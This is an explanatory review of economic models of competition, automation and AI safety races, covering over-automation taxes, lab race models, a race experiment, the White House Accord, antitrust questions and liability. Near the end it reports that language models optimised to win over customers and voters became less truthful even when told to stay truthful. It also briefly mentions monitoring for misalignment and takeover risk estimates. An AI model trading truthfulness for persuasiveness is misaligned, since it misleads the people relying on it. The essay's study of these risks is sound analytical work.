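In this model, a policy can reduce over-automation only if it changes what a firm gains or loses by automating one more task. A universal basic income does not do this if everyone receives the same payment whatever firms do. It raises sales by a fixed amount, and ten firms still automate 37 percent of their tasks. A tax on profits also fails. If the government takes 30 percent, the firm keeps 70 percent of the saving and bears 70 percent of the loss, so its best choice stays the same.

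Giving workers a share of profits lowers adoption slightly, because they spend part of it on the industry's products. But even if the ten firms handed over all their profits, the adoption rate would fall only from 0.37 to about 0.35. Retraining does more to narrow the gap between actual and jointly optimal adoption. If displaced workers recovered 70 percent of their wages instead of 40, both the lost sales per task and the gap would halve. The gap would narrow only because the jointly optimal rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.25, as automation became less harmful. The firms' own rate would also rise slightly, from 0.37 to 0.385.

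An agreement among all ten firms would solve the problem if they kept to it. But each would gain by breaking it, and firms can't easily observe how much their competitors automate. If only five cooperated, those five would automate 25 percent of their tasks, while the other five would stay at 37 percent and benefit from the first group's restraint.

The policy that works is a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on competitors, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With ten firms, this is 0.27. Adding it to the 0.03 that each firm already counts lowers the adoption rate to 0.10. The government would need to know which tasks firms had automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. A country that acted alone might drive the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that the tax loses its purpose once AI becomes so cheap that automating everything maximises joint profit. The remaining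 problem would be how to distribute income, and a basic income funded by a profit tax would address that better than the automation tax.

### Whether the lost spending comes back

The model covers spending within one industry. In a whole economy, other spending may replace what one group cuts, such as spending by the owners who profit from automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that wealthy owners save more and buy different things, and that a firm making cheap goods can't quickly switch to luxuries. In the example, owners would have to spend three quarters of the savings from automation on the industry's own products to make up for the lost sales.

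Lower wages could also discourage automation, because they reduce the saving from replacing people. But they would eliminate the problem only if they fell to the cost of AI, which in the example would mean a 40 percent pay cut for everyone who kept a job.

A harder objection is that interest rates would adjust to restore total spending. If automation shifts income to owners who save more of it, the extra saving lowers interest rates, so other people and firms borrow and spend more. Sales then move from one industry to another, with no overall loss for a tax to correct. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions. They argue that the loss is real if interest rates are already near zero and can't fall far enough, or if displaced workers can't borrow against future earnings. Their model includes neither interest rates nor borrowing, so they have yet to work out this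 defence formally.

Another difficulty is that the basic model adds up profits and wages in money but doesn't count what buyers gain from lower prices. Firms in the model sell as many goods as before, at a price that falls until buyers take them all. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates consumers' gains when AI also increases output. The model therefore gives good reason to think that competing firms ignore the sales their rivals lose, but much weaker reason to think that society as a whole ends up poorer.

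The effect has not appeared in economic data either. It would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, most clearly in industries with many small competitors, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that this would take more displacement than has occurred. Fortune (2026) reported that the American job market was broadly stable, with one notable exception. Stanford researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to other workers since late 2022. They also found that entry-level jobs grew where AI assists people instead of replacing them.

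### Concentration as a parameter

The most widely applicable part of the model is the fraction 1/N, each firm's internalised share of the harm. For firms of equal size, 1/N equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), so the adoption rate can be written as (s − ℓ × HHI) ÷ k. This form allows projections to include market concentration directly.

The formula also works for unequal firms if each bears the harm in proportion to its sales. Suppose five of the ten firms merge. The merged firm has half the market, so it counts half the lost sales and automates 25 percent of its tasks. The other five still automate 37 percent, so the industry's average is 31 percent. The merger raises the HHI from 0.10 to 0.30 (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²), and the formula also gives 31 percent.

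This doesn't make mergers desirable, because the model includes the benefit of concentration but leaves out the usual objection to monopoly, that a monopolist restricts output to raise its price. A monopolist can't do that here because each firm produces a fixed amount.

A monopolist also ignores any harm that falls outside its industry. In the example, it automates 10 percent of its tasks because it counts only the 0.3 in sales it loses with each automated task, although the displaced worker loses 0.6 in income. With these numbers, a government that valued workers' income as highly as profits would allow no automation. Similarly, if displaced workers suffer because they can't borrow, a single firm has no more reason to consider this than ten firms do.

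The internalised share of a harm is the HHI multiplied by the fraction of the harm that falls on the industry. Suppose AI-enabled fraud does $100 million of damage and AI companies bear $20 million of it through lost customers. A monopolist would take 20 percent of the harm into account, each of three equal firms about 7 percent, and each of ten equal firms 2 percent. If the industry bore almost none of the damage, the number of firms would hardly matter. A catastrophe that hit all developers would fall partly on the industry, but in that case the number of competitors also affects how hard each one races.

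### Adoption faster than retraining

Firms may also ignore how their timing affects other firms' workers. In Levy Yeyati's *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), AI eventually replaces a fixed amount of routine work, and only the speed varies. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, so layoffs peak in the middle. If AI will replace 20 percent of routine jobs, layoffs might peak at 1 percent of those jobs a year on a slow path and 3 percent on a path three times as fast.

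Displaced workers either retrain or permanently give up looking for work. They are more likely to give up when layoffs outpace retraining and when wages in the remaining occupations are low. Faster adoption therefore leaves more people permanently out of work, even though AI eventually replaces the same number of jobs. Workers who stay in the labor force may eventually earn more because fewer people compete for their jobs, so average wages could rise while others remain out of work.

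Levy Yeyati finds that the best speed of adoption is slower than the one firms choose, since each firm ignores how its layoffs crowd retraining programs and the job market. This result follows partly from the assumptions that faster adoption brings the gains from automation forward without increasing their eventual size, and that people who give up never return. If a government expanded retraining capacity, the best speed would be higher. The HHI of a product market doesn't capture the harm from crowding, because workers from many industries compete for the same training places and jobs.

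## Races between AI developers and the number of competitors

Unlike companies that adopt AI, which mostly compete on cost, AI developers also compete to be first. The first to build a far more capable system may win most of the market, so a developer gains from speed partly at its rivals' expense. Race models calculate how much risk developers accept to move faster, and how this changes with the number of competitors.

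This line of work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut adds danger only if the team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams join, so each team cuts more. Suppose capability varies over the same range as safety, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If the teams know one another's capabilities,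 these chances rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

### A fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask what happens when an industry divides the same resources among more firms. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI.

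Suppose the industry has 120,000 chips. A single firm that owned them all would have no rival to beat and might use half of them for safety. If six firms owned 20,000 each, every firm could improve its chance of building AGI first by moving chips from safety to speed, and each might keep only a fifth for safety. The industry would then use 96,000 chips for speed instead of 60,000, with no increase in the total. AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to end in disaster.

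As the number of firms grows, the danger eventually becomes so high that even the winner of the race has an expected loss. Firms keep racing beyond this critical market size because each would rather win than have a rival win, even though all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of destroying every firm, each worth $100 billion, and a 40 percent chance of bringing its builder another $100 billion. The builder's expected loss is $20 billion (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100), but a firm that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected loss of $60 billion.

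Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because constraints that apply to every firm relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. An AI executive could therefore warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and invest billions in development without contradiction.

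The critical market size also determines whether limits on computing power make AGI safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. In an industry with few firms, they can make it safer, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but beyond the critical size they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted chips in a concentrated industry could therefore delay AGI and still raise the risk that it ends in disaster.

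Not all race models predict that more firms mean more danger. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more reduces recklessness.

### When a lab accepts a month of delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how large the effect of competition could be. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research throughout this period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also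 wins a prize, which represents commercial leadership.

Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Each month of delay lowers the hazard at all later stages by about 8 percent, but it also adds a month of exposure to the AI systems already in use. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, and measures it as the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. When labs use half of their computing power for capability research, V is about 0.083, enough to lower a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent.

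A lab accepts the delay if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value at the end, set at one half. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a lab one year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level.

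The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by arriving a month earlier with the danger its speed adds. The lab gets its money sooner, which is worth r, and improves its chance of the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. As in the layoff model, it counts only 1/N of the harm, so it will wait a month only if waiting reduces the hazard by at least N times its gain from speed.

With three labs, a racing lab will wait only if each month of delay reduces the hazard by at least 8.25 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of this, and another 0.50 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard. The remaining 7.5 comes from the prize (0.075 × 2 × 0.5). Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all labs arrive together and nobody's chance of winning changes. The rule also reflects the whole hazard. Discounting is then the only reason not to wait, so a month's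 delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of what a racing lab requires.

### Two, three and four labs

In Gan's main scenario, the value of a month (V) rises with the speed of research, because fast development leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. Labs speed up until V reaches the level at which they would accept a delay, or until they have no computing power left to move into research. The table gives the results.

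| | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Four labs already use everything that safety research leaves them, so adding a fifth has no effect. For N equal labs, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1/N, so the formula also gives the speed of research at a given level of market concentration.

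These comparisons assume that the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given speed, however many labs it has. This assumption isolates the labs' incentives but may be unrealistic, since something can go wrong at each additional lab. Gan therefore also tried a fixed hazard per lab. In that version, the pressure from the prize is greatest with three labs and weakens as more join, so each lab may slow down. Total risk still rose steadily as the number of labs increased from one to five.

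A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Labs can still finish in under six years because the model assumes their computing power doubles every six months. If the common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 percent. The takeoff period would then last 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Even the strict rule maximises only the labs' joint value, which excludes what customers would gain from earlier progress and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. It therefore doesn't determine how much risk society should accept, which is the question in Jones's work.

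### How much of the race comes from the prize

If the labs drew lots for the prize, speed would no longer help them win it. The three labs would then use 0.33 percent of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 percent. This change alone would close 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule.

The prize's share of the gap is smaller if another change comes first. If each lab had to count all the hazard its research creates, while the prize still rewarded speed, labs would use 3.1 percent of their computing power for research and the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the prize would then close the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the prize and the uncounted hazard multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in hazard to offset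 any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

Gan repeated the calculation assuming that racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, and refitted the inputs so that three racing labs again used half of their computing power for research. A lab then accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by at least 1.7 percent, about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. A common rule would lower the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent. Removing the prize closes 69 percent of this gap if that step comes first and 20 percent if it comes second, an average of 44 percent. At this lower level of danger, the harm that labs impose on each other explains more of the race than the prize does.

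### One lab's restraint and open publication

In Gan's main scenario, if only one of three labs adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 percent, the other two lower theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the first lab lowers its share only to 10 percent, the others lower theirs to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent. The risk would fall to 52 percent if all three labs adopted the 10 percent limit.

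Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about a single firm's commitment to slow down, because in their model competitors should respond by slowing down too. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's value. If it is worth less, they speed up. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times the rest of a lab's value, so rivals don't respond to small slowdowns and slow down only in response to large ones.

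A voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold either. Once they had all slowed to the level of the common rule, another month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 percent. Each lab would still need a reduction of 8.25 percent to justify that month, so each would gain by breaking the pledge.

Open publication removes this temptation, because if every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A lab's research would advance this shared frontier only a third as fast as it would advance a private one, while adding as much danger as before. The lab would therefore get a third of the gain in time and bear a third of the hazard, the same balance as under a common rule. Average research would fall to 0.06 percent.

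Actual publication would fall short of this because a lab that published after six months would keep a six-month head start, and labs could hold back their best findings. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive whatever the labs published.

### What Gan assumes and where the result fails

The 7.5 percent that Gan attributes to the prize rests on an assumption that racing labs use half of their computing power for capability research. Gan chose κ so that the model would reproduce this share, so the figure doesn't measure competitive pressure. The calculation shows that discounting and partial harm, which together come to 0.75 percent, can't explain such fast research if a month's delay would lower the hazard by 8.3 percent, but it can't show that labs behave this way. The outcome is also very sensitive to κ. Halving κ lowers research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power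 and the risk from 75 to 49 percent, while doubling it raises research to the limit of 95 percent.

Most of the other inputs are also assumptions. Gan takes the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan derives the benefit of safety research from the same scenario's estimate that strict government oversight would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan chose the values for the size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of computing power.

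The lower case of 25 percent is a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. These figures include scenarios without a rapid takeoff, so the risk during one should be higher. But the explanation based on the prize fails if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. At 10 percent, a month's delay lowers the hazard by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent labs would require to accept the delay without a prize. They would then exceed the assumed speed even without a prize, so the model doesn't need the prize to explain why they race.

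No value of κ reproduces the assumed speed if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more danger. For a nine-month takeoff, the added danger is 6.4 percent a month instead of 2.6, while the benefit of additional safety knowledge stays at about 11 percent. If κ remains at 0.075, labs race at the 95 percent limit.

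The case for delay depends above all on safety research making later systems less dangerous. Without that effect, waiting would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Gan also fixes each lab's safety effort and leaves out its income from customers during the takeoff. Each lab commits to one speed for the whole period, so it can't slow down after seeing a rival do so.

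### Firms that respond to each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in institutions, advances at a constant rate that neither firm controls. While either firm is beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits; otherwise they face no risk. Racing means developing at top speed, and pacing means staying level with the threshold.

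Suppose a firm at top speed gains one unit of capability a year. Each unit raises its own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the safety threshold advances by half a unit a year. If two firms keep pace with the threshold instead of racing, each gives up half a unit a year and loses 5 percentage points of profit growth (0.5 × (20 − 10)). If the hazard beyond the threshold is below 5 percent a year, the profit growth lost through lasting restraint outweighs the benefit of avoiding the hazard, and both firms race.

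A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 10 points of growth (0.5 × 20). If the hazard is above 10 percent a year, slowing down for a while is worth that loss, so both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5 and 10 percent, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. Both would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

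Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth to stay safe. If the threshold advanced by 0.8 units a year, the two limits would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2 and 4 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, so pacing would also be easier if firms counted some of the harm to society.

### Hidden progress

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag. If two firms have been pacing at half speed and one secretly starts to race at top speed, a six-month lag lets it build a lead equal to three months of development at top speed. The rival can race in response, but it can't eliminate the lead.

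In the example above, with a discount rate of 12 percent a year and a hazard of 5.1 percent, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than about three months. They can keep pacing with a lag of up to 17 months at a hazard of 5.5 percent, and with a lag of 11 years at 8 percent. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most when the danger is barely large enough to justify restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

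Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information, because in their model teams choose their safety level once and can't punish a rival for speeding up. Knowing that a competitor is close therefore only gives them a reason to reduce safety. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that revealing capabilities can raise or lower risk, depending on whether the rivals turn out to be far apart or close together. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning (a high κ in Gan's model).

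Labs may also have private information about the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two labs that each receive warnings and can share them. A lab that tells its competitor about an imminent risk may appear to be exaggerating to slow the competitor down, so the two may fail to act together even when the evidence is strong.

### An experiment with 338 people

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 participants each played a company competing with one other participant to develop a technology.

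In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe, and 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had moved further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

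Unsafe choices created a risk that the winner would lose everything earned in the game. This risk peaked at 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who always chose Unsafe. In the 90 percent group, two players who chose Unsafe for nine rounds would each have earned 68 points, with a 90 percent chance of losing them, while two who always chose Safe would each have kept 59.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no significant difference, and players chose Unsafe frequently in all three groups. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either.

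The researchers also looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level with their opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

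Imitation fits the idea that one developer's haste makes others hurry. But the experiment can't show how much danger competition adds, because every participant had exactly one rival and nobody played alone or against several for comparison. Players who chose Unsafe also risked only their own earnings, whereas in the race models the danger falls on everyone.

### The White House Accord and antitrust law

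In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

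The Accord asks each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee also provide oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and Gan notes that it includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

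In Gan's model, such an agreement can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If audits led all three labs to raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would cut it to 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The model doesn't test how well the audits would work.

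An agreement to limit the speed of AI development could be illegal. The Associated Press reported in September 2026, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, that chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

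Such agreements raise antitrust concerns because competitors who jointly restrict what they produce can usually charge more for it. American law allows some cooperation on research and technical standards. Courts judge qualifying projects under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan argues for treating limits on the pace of research separately from agreements on prices or output. But the model includes neither prices nor demand, so it can't show that customers would be better off. A slowdown would give them more computing power at today's level of capability, but they would wait longer for better models.

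Fudenberg and Koh's results make it harder to distinguish lawful pacing from an illegal agreement. In their model, two firms can pace without a contract because each watches the other and expects it to respond. American law generally allows competitors to make similar choices independently. But where both racing and pacing are possible, public statements may determine which one the firms expect. Those statements could help the firms avoid a catastrophe, and could also be used as evidence of an illegal agreement.

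A common government rule would not require the companies to agree among themselves, and it would bind any that wanted to cheat. Critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms' profits. That objection can't be settled with either Gan's model or Fudenberg and Koh's, because both take the number of competitors as given and leave out the prices they charge.

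## When competition makes firms more careful

In the race models, safety slows a developer down and wins it no customers. But competition can make firms more careful where customers notice failures and take their business elsewhere. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) develops the theory for ordinary products such as cars, toys and medicines.

Consumers pay less for a product that they expect to injure them. Suppose a product does $10 of harm per unit on average, and courts make the producer pay $6 of it. Well-informed buyers will then pay $4 less, so the producer bears the whole $10. A producer that makes its product safer can also sell more, and its rivals respond by producing less. Daughety and Reinganum call this the business-stealing effect. It benefits the firm but not society, so three or more firms selling very similar products can spend more on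 safety than is best for society.

Each firm still spends less than a monopolist would, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety research. The business-stealing effect may also disappear if firms compete on price. Rivals then respond to a safer product by cutting their prices, which makes the improvement less profitable.

### One AI provider and several competing customers

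Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies similar reasoning to a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several rival firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it may give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider bears none of this loss directly.

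The companies act in four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies choose how many trips to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy them all.

More training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Suppose doubling the training data halves the avoidable cost of accidents, and customers see the agencies' trips as close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). The table uses Tsoy's formulas to show what happens when one agency's training lowers its costs by $1 a trip. Gains are per trip this agency sells.

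| | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the agency itself | $1.19 | $1.41 |
| Gain to all the companies together | $0.71 | $0.38 |
| Gain to companies and customers together | $1.36 | $1.19 |
| Safety level each agency chooses (two agencies = 100) | 100 | 80 |

When one of five agencies improves its chatbot, it gains more than the $1 it saves because it also takes customers from its rivals, who lose $1.03. The five agencies together gain only 38 cents because lower costs lead to lower prices. If they chose their safety level jointly to maximise profit, they would therefore use only about half as much safety data. The best amount for agencies and customers combined is 8 percent below what five competing agencies choose and 7 percent above what two choose.

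Each additional competitor makes the agencies less careful. With five agencies instead of two, each sells fewer trips and so invests less in safety, and avoidable accidents cost 25 percent more per trip. Even so, competing agencies are more careful than they would be if they agreed on a safety level.

The provider may invest too little in training because it can't collect the full value of its work. Suppose that spending another dollar on training would save each of five agencies 40 cents on their own training, or $2 in total. If the provider can recover half of the savings through fees, it only gets its dollar back and has no reason to spend it. The agencies would gain if they all paid the provider more, but each negotiates separately, and one that paid more would be funding training that also helps its rivals.

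This doesn't necessarily make the chatbots less safe, because agencies add training until they reach the level of safety they want. But it wastes money, since five agencies each pay for training the provider could have done once. If the provider serves enough firms, it may train the model so thoroughly that none of them adds anything. The provider then determines the final level of safety, and it invests more as it gains customers.

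Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing in this model, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Minimum safety standards can raise investment, but very strict ones may drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy also models several providers and finds that competition between them lowers fees without changing investment in safety. In this version, providers don't race to release a model or try to win customers with a safer one, so it is weak evidence about competition between AI developers. The analysis also covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as developers add training data, not catastrophic risk.

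### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two developers choosing when to release their technologies. In the first of two periods, each developer either releases its technology, which reveals whether it is safe, or tests it privately and decides in the second period whether to release it. If a released technology proves unsafe, its developer pays damages and withdraws it. A developer that releases a safe technology first keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters.

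Suppose the market yields $100 million in profit per period. Each technology has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe, in which case a developer serving the whole market would pay $120 million in damages. Early release therefore loses $10 million on average (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120). If private testing is perfect, the developers would maximize their combined profit by waiting.

Now suppose the first to release keeps 75 percent of the market. When both technologies are safe, being first is worth an extra $25 million. If the technologies' faults are unrelated, both are safe a quarter of the time, so the advantage averages $6.25 million. That is less than the $10 million loss from releasing alone, but more than the $5 million each developer loses if both release early and split the market. Each will therefore release early if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven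 by fear of missing out.

If the technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe half the time. The advantage is then worth $12.5 million, and each developer releases early whatever the other does.

Similarity between technologies can also delay release. Suppose tests catch 85 percent of unsafe technologies and the first developer to release keeps just 52 percent of the market. If the two technologies are identical, a developer can learn whether its own is safe by watching its rival release first. A developer that releases alone earns $16 million over the two periods, while its rival earns $24 million by waiting. If both wait, each earns $16.7 million. Neither therefore releases first, although a single early release would raise their joint profit from $33 million to $40 million.

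This delay costs the developers money but may be good for everyone else. If customers gain as much from a safe technology as the developers earn, waiting is better for society when an unsafe release would do more than about $277 million of harm. Competition then makes the developers more careful because each hopes the other will take the risk.

Which effect is stronger depends largely on the danger. As the chance that a technology is unsafe rises, the typical problem shifts from developers racing to release it to developers waiting longer than would maximize their joint profit. Once the danger is high enough, neither developer releases early, with or without competition.

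Choi and colleagues recommend setting damages below the full harm, because a developer ignores the benefits to its customers as well as the harm to others. If an unsafe release would do $600 million of harm, and a safe one would give customers $2 of benefit for every $1 of profit to the developer, damages of $200 million would give a monopolist the right incentive. Two competitors might still race to release first, so governments would also have to reduce the advantage of being first or restrict early release. The model doesn't cover how much developers spend on making their systems safer.

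Similar technologies also leave customers with fewer alternatives. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves that someone who consults several biased AI systems can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one, provided the person's goals lie roughly between those of the systems. For example, a buyer who cares about both price and quality can benefit from two shopping assistants, one that overvalues low prices and one that overvalues quality. If both assistants run on the same model and therefore share a bias, competition between them does not give the buyer this protection.

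### Why drug companies rarely skip safety tests

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they rarely compete by neglecting safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributes this to regulation, liability and customer demand, which together make companies bear the consequences of their failures. A company can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it, so skipping required trials wouldn't get the drug to market sooner. If the drug later harms patients, the company faces lawsuits and loses doctors' trust.

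Askell and colleagues argued that AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures. Customers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Little regulation dealt specifically with AI in 2019. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, although Choi and colleagues note that the European Commission has proposed delaying parts of it until 2027. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the comparison with drugs and describes approval requirements as minimal or nonexistent for most uses of AI.

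A good reputation can partly replace regulation, but competition may make that reputation less valuable to a firm. Chen and Hua (2017) found that a firm gains less from protecting its reputation when its rivals' products become more similar to its own, so society needs stronger liability. Trout (2025) reviewed this literature in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and concluded that market pressure works better for accidents that hurt customers than for those that hurt outsiders. Firms also tend to take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues in the article for compulsory insurance.

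### Which harms competition can reduce

Competition rewards safety only if the firm also suffers from the harm. This depends on who bears the harm, how soon it appears and whether buyers can see it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Under Tsoy's formulas, five travel agencies invest enough in safety only if at least 82 percent of the avoidable harm comes back to them as fines, damages or lost business. With two agencies, investment is too low even if all of the harm comes back to them. These thresholds depend on the numbers in the example, but they show that the extra care from competition is easily lost when others bear part of the harm.

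A chatbot's bad advice can meet this condition. A traveller who loses money on a wrongly cancelled booking will usually find out within weeks, complain to the agency and perhaps book elsewhere next time. If the agencies bear 90 percent of the harm in this way, five competitors invest about 4 percent more than the best amount.

The result changes if customers can't tell good advice from bad. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. The models became less truthful, even when explicitly told to stay truthful. When buyers reward advice that sounds convincing, competition can make bad advice more common.

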